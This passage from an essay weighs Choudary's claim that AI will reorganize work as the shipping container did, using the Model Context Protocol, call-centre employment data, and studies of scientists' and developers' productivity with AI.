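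The same is true inside a company. In *AI Won't Save the Kingdoms We Built*, cutlefish argues that AI can help teams see how their work depends on other teams' work and notice conflicts earlier, but cannot replace clear ownership and decision rights. Evans observes that companies turn improvised routines into formal software partly because they need security, audit and accountability. A company will still need these if it relies on AI to connect its improvised routines.

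### Whether AI agents need standards themselves

AI agents are a test case for Choudary's idea because they are the users best able to work without a common format. If translating between formats makes it unnecessary to agree on one, the agents' developers should have little need for shared standards.

AI companies have adopted a shared protocol anyway. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a set of rules for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, in November 2024, and its competitors OpenAI and Google announced support the following spring. The same arithmetic as before explains why. Connecting five AI applications to twenty tools one by one takes 100 connectors, while a shared protocol needs 25 adapters, one for each application and each tool.

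The protocol standardizes less than older data-exchange schemes tried to. It specifies how an application finds out what a tool can do, sends it a request and receives the result. The tool's purpose is described in ordinary language, which the model interprets. The shipping container standard was much the same in that it covered the container's size, strength and lifting points and left the contents to the shipper.

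This counts against the idea that AI can do without agreement, but supports a more modest version of Choudary's argument, that companies may need to agree on much less than before because a model can interpret whatever arrives through the shared connection. A narrow standard should also be easier to negotiate than one digital language for all of construction. Choudary allows for this in the interview, where he says "completely open protocols" will be needed for different formats to work together, with control concentrated at other points in the system.

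Agents that deal with other companies will probably need more than a shared connection. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) describes an economy in which every consumer and business has an agent, so that the two sides can communicate easily and consumers can choose from more sellers. According to the paper, the gains depend on how developers design the agents and how many people use them. The Model Context Protocol can carry an order from a buyer's agent to a seller's system, but it does not determine whether the buyer has to pay if the agent misunderstood what the buyer wanted.

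## Where AI differs from the container

Choudary himself draws one contrast, that the container needed an agreed standard and AI may not. He says less about several other differences. AI does work itself and keeps improving, and people have to check what it produces. He also expects AI to bring stages of production back together, whereas he credits the container with spreading them out. These differences don't undermine his claim that reorganization can matter more than faster tasks, but they make the container a poor guide to what will happen to workers and firms.

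### Replacing workers directly

A container only holds goods. It destroyed jobs at the docks, but it could not fill the jobs it helped create elsewhere, so the factories that took advantage of reliable freight still had to hire people. AI might fill some of the jobs it helps create. For example, if cheap market research lets more small companies sell abroad, those companies will need contracts, product descriptions and customer support in new languages, and AI can do much of that work too.

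Choudary told CXOTalk that fears about job security are "genuine", and that in earlier waves of technology the new jobs were not necessarily open to people who had lost the old ones. But he also reassured viewers that "there is a place for you to fit in in the new system." History is weaker evidence for that promise if AI can also fill the new places. His example of a future role is the "sensor", a well-paid person who spots opportunities and faint signs of change while others carry out the work with AI. He said AI cannot do the sensor's job, but in the same conversation he warned people not to build a career on whatever AI cannot do today, and that warning applies to sensors too.

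Constant improvement also makes it riskier for firms to reorganize. Shipowners committed to container ships once the rules for the box had settled in 1965. A firm that redesigns its workflows around this year's AI models may have to do it again next year. Choudary told The OSVerse that three things are changing at once: what the models can do, which of those abilities a company uses, and how its employees change their work in response. A cautious firm could reasonably wait instead of making the bets he recommends.

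Call centres are a good place to look for AI directly replacing workers, because answering customers' questions is close to what chatbots do. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce data company Revelio Labs in October 2026, puts worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Each of the last eight quarters has shown a year-on-year fall, after 62 quarters without one. In middle-income countries, call centre jobs used to grow in step with other office and administrative jobs. After ChatGPT appeared, they stalled or declined while other white-collar work kept growing. A general slump in office hiring is therefore an unlikely explanation, but other causes specific to call centres are possible, such as customers switching to apps and websites.

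Departing workers' next jobs support Choudary's warning about new jobs. Half of those who moved went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% found better-paid work in areas such as technical support and software.

But the decline is small, and some places have escaped it. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that Philippine outsourcing, which includes much more than call centres, is still growing and employed about 1.9 million people in 2025. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, gave Fortune (2026) an explanation that resembles Choudary's account of freight. When AI lowers the language barrier, companies can hire more easily across borders. Fortune cites earlier research which found that automatically translating eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. Others think the industry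 survives because of AI's weaknesses, in which case better models could still eliminate the jobs.

Choudary also expects many people to keep their jobs but lose their bargaining power. His example is driving, where Google Maps took over navigation, so drivers no longer needed to know the city, and Uber's algorithm then set their pay. He calls such jobs "below the algorithm", while the data scientists who build the algorithm work above it. He expects the same in knowledge work as AI narrows the gap between skilled and less skilled staff. The container has no equivalent, because it did not learn from the dockers. If Choudary is right, AI's direct effect on tasks matters a great deal, because it lets a company reorganize work to its employees' disadvantage.

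He told O'Shaughnessy something similar about beginners. Firms may find it easier to use AI than to train a novice, so fewer people will get the chance to develop the judgment that employers expect of senior staff. Here too the indirect effect depends on AI first replacing people at particular tasks.

### Checking the output

A manufacturer can leave a sealed container alone until it arrives, but people who use AI for skilled work often have to check the result.

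In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) analyzed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Respondents reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and putting most of that time back into research. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk, and many wanted better ways to verify AI's output. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu said that discovery still depends on kinds of work that AI may not yet do very well. The survey relies on scientists' own estimates, and most of the study's authors work for Google, which sells AI.

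*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study for OpenAI, examined over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had exchanged with ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the request called for greater expertise. In an accompanying survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because it would help them finish tasks faster, which is the way of thinking about AI that Choudary criticizes.

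Software gives a more detailed picture of where the gains go. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The gains shrink as the work gets closer to a finished product:

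| Measure of output | Multiple of the level expected without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, which they measure by commits, therefore rose by 180%, while releases rose by only 30%. They also looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the three months after launch.

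Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for a reviewer's time. A simplified version of their model, which assumes that code and human effort carry equal weight and both start at 1, shows how much this limits the gains:

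output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. If AI doubles the amount of code and human effort stays the same, output rises by about 21%. An unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

These results fit Choudary's complaint that companies speed up tasks without changing the workflow. Demirer made much the same point to Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity*, and suggested that companies use smaller teams and move people to the later stages, where work piles up. But better models could also clear the bottleneck by reviewing and releasing the code themselves. That would be further automation, and it wouldn't require the new forms of organizing that Choudary predicts.

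A company can also produce more work without a fundamental redesign. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) covers 802 developers over 28 months at a firm that ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. But a pull request is only an intermediate step, so customers did not necessarily receive twice as much useful software.

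### Splitting production up or joining it together

Choudary forecasts reintegration, the opposite of what happened in the container story. He bases this forecast on products whose parts are improving quickly and affect one another. For example, the range of an electric car depends on the battery, the charger and the charging network. A company that controls all three can adjust each to suit the others and learn from the results. Reintegration would reverse what he described to O'Shaughnessy as 50 years of movement away from vertical integration, first through outsourcing and then through cloud computing.

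Both could be right under different conditions. Specialists can work separately when the connection between their parts is stable, as it is for a ball bearing of fixed size that arrives on time. If the connection keeps changing, a single firm has an advantage. Companies would then integrate while AI is changing fast and separate again once it settles. Choudary did not give such a rule in the interview, and without one he could count either outcome as a success.

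His forecast of reintegration is also hard to reconcile with coordination without consensus. If AI makes it easy for companies with different systems to work together, they have less reason to combine. One possible answer is that information and decisions come together in one company while production stays separate. Shein still relies on partner factories, for example, but it controls the data about which designs sell and which factories make them best. Reintegration of this kind would preserve the specialists that the container encouraged, but make them more dependent on whoever coordinates them. Tesla, his other example, is closer to vertical integration in the usual sense.

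The book also contains a case where separate specialists were not enough. According to Manu's review on the Manuscrypts blog, the YouTube star MrBeast, who had no restaurant experience, started a burger chain by combining his online audience with outside cooking and delivery services. Connecting these parts was easy, but the business failed because quality control was poor and nobody took responsibility for the whole process.

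### Agriculture as a comparison

In the same interview, Choudary said AI is a more fundamental change than electricity and is probably closer to the shift to agriculture, wood or minerals. His estimate of AI's importance seems to have grown since he wrote *Reshuffle*. According to the reading notes, the book uses electricity as the analogy, comparing people who fixate on automation to someone who tries to understand electricity by asking whether lamplighters will lose their jobs.

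The agriculture comparison also involves a different mechanism from the container comparison. Choudary reasons that AI changes the basic input to production, so people will have to build a new production system on top of it. Farming gave people a new supply of food and fibre, while the container improved the links between existing producers. In Choudary's three-cost scheme, agriculture mainly lowers the cost of production, yet he criticizes executives for thinking of AI as a production technology.

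AI could do both, and Choudary has not abandoned the container comparison, which he used in the same conversation to explain coordination. But if AI's main effect turns out to be a cheap supply of thinking, the comparison covers only part of what AI does, and perhaps not the most important part.

The two comparisons also suggest very different timescales. Farming took thousands of years to transform societies, but Choudary said on CXOTalk that a shift like generative AI typically leads to "a total reshuffle over the next five to 10 years". He told O'Shaughnessy that we are like people who have learned to make the ground more fertile but do not yet know they will one day make clothes from cotton. If we know so little, his advice to picture the competition a year ahead will help a manager only with the smaller changes.

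### Testing the comparison

Choudary could say in advance what would show that reorganization had begun, even if nobody can yet measure what a reorganized system would achieve. On CXOTalk, he advised watching whether teams ask why a workflow exists or only how to speed it up, but that shows a company's intentions more than its results.

The container story suggests stronger tests. Firms that redesign their workflows should gain far more than firms that give the same AI tools to staff in their existing roles. Work should also move between firms. For instance, manufacturers might stop hiring outside lawyers for routine contracts, or software companies might take over customer support. Profits should shift towards whoever controls the new connections. If none of this has happened by 2035, the end of Choudary's five to ten years, he will have been wrong about AI, even if it has made many tasks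 much faster.

The studies of developers, scientists and call centres did not measure any of these things. Demirer and colleagues counted what developers produced, and Revelio Labs counted jobs. Neither recorded which work firms kept in-house and which they bought from others. We would expect small gains in finished output and slow job losses in the early years of a change like containerization, but also if AI only speeds up tasks within industries that otherwise stay the same.

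Another problem is that Choudary chose a technology already famous for its effects. A fairer test would start with many technologies that once seemed likely to connect an industry and count how many went on to reorganize it. Even the container would have counted as a failure for part of its history, since someone who predicted a revolution from the steel boxes of the 1920s would have waited more than 30 years for it.

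To check his ideas, Choudary turned 16 years of notes into a knowledge graph, a searchable digital map of linked concepts, and used it to find places where the book was inconsistent with the rest of his thinking. He also runs case studies from different industries through it to see which of his concepts apply. This may expose contradictions, but a graph made from his own notes is likely to turn up his own ideas in almost any case. An independent test would need cases he did not choose and his agreement beforehand on which results would count as failures.

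Reviewers have raised related objections. The reading notes are admiring but include a warning that anyone who wants "regression tables and controlled studies" will be frustrated, and that Choudary sometimes glosses over how hard his ideas are to implement. In a Goodreads review, Nari Kannan expects slower change than Choudary does because companies guard their data from the firms that make AI models. Another reviewer, Patrick, suspects that people will not take the time to rethink their systems. Competition may partly overcome that reluctance. Most shipowners did not have to be visionaries, because once a few had converted their ships, the others risked losing customers.

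The reading notes also criticize Choudary for treating coordination as fairly neutral and neglecting the unequal power that often comes with it. This criticism applies less to his interviews. On CXOTalk, he predicted "winner-take-most" markets because an AI system with more data works better, attracts more users and so collects more data. Shipping containers don't create this advantage because any manufacturer can build them to a published standard, so the prediction draws more on his work on platforms than on the history of freight.

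He also expects income to shift from labour to capital, and said governments will need "completely new mechanisms" for taxation and redistribution. He did not say what these should be. The container tax that paid for New York dockers' guaranteed income also sent traffic to other ports, and a country that taxed AI when others did not could likewise drive business abroad.
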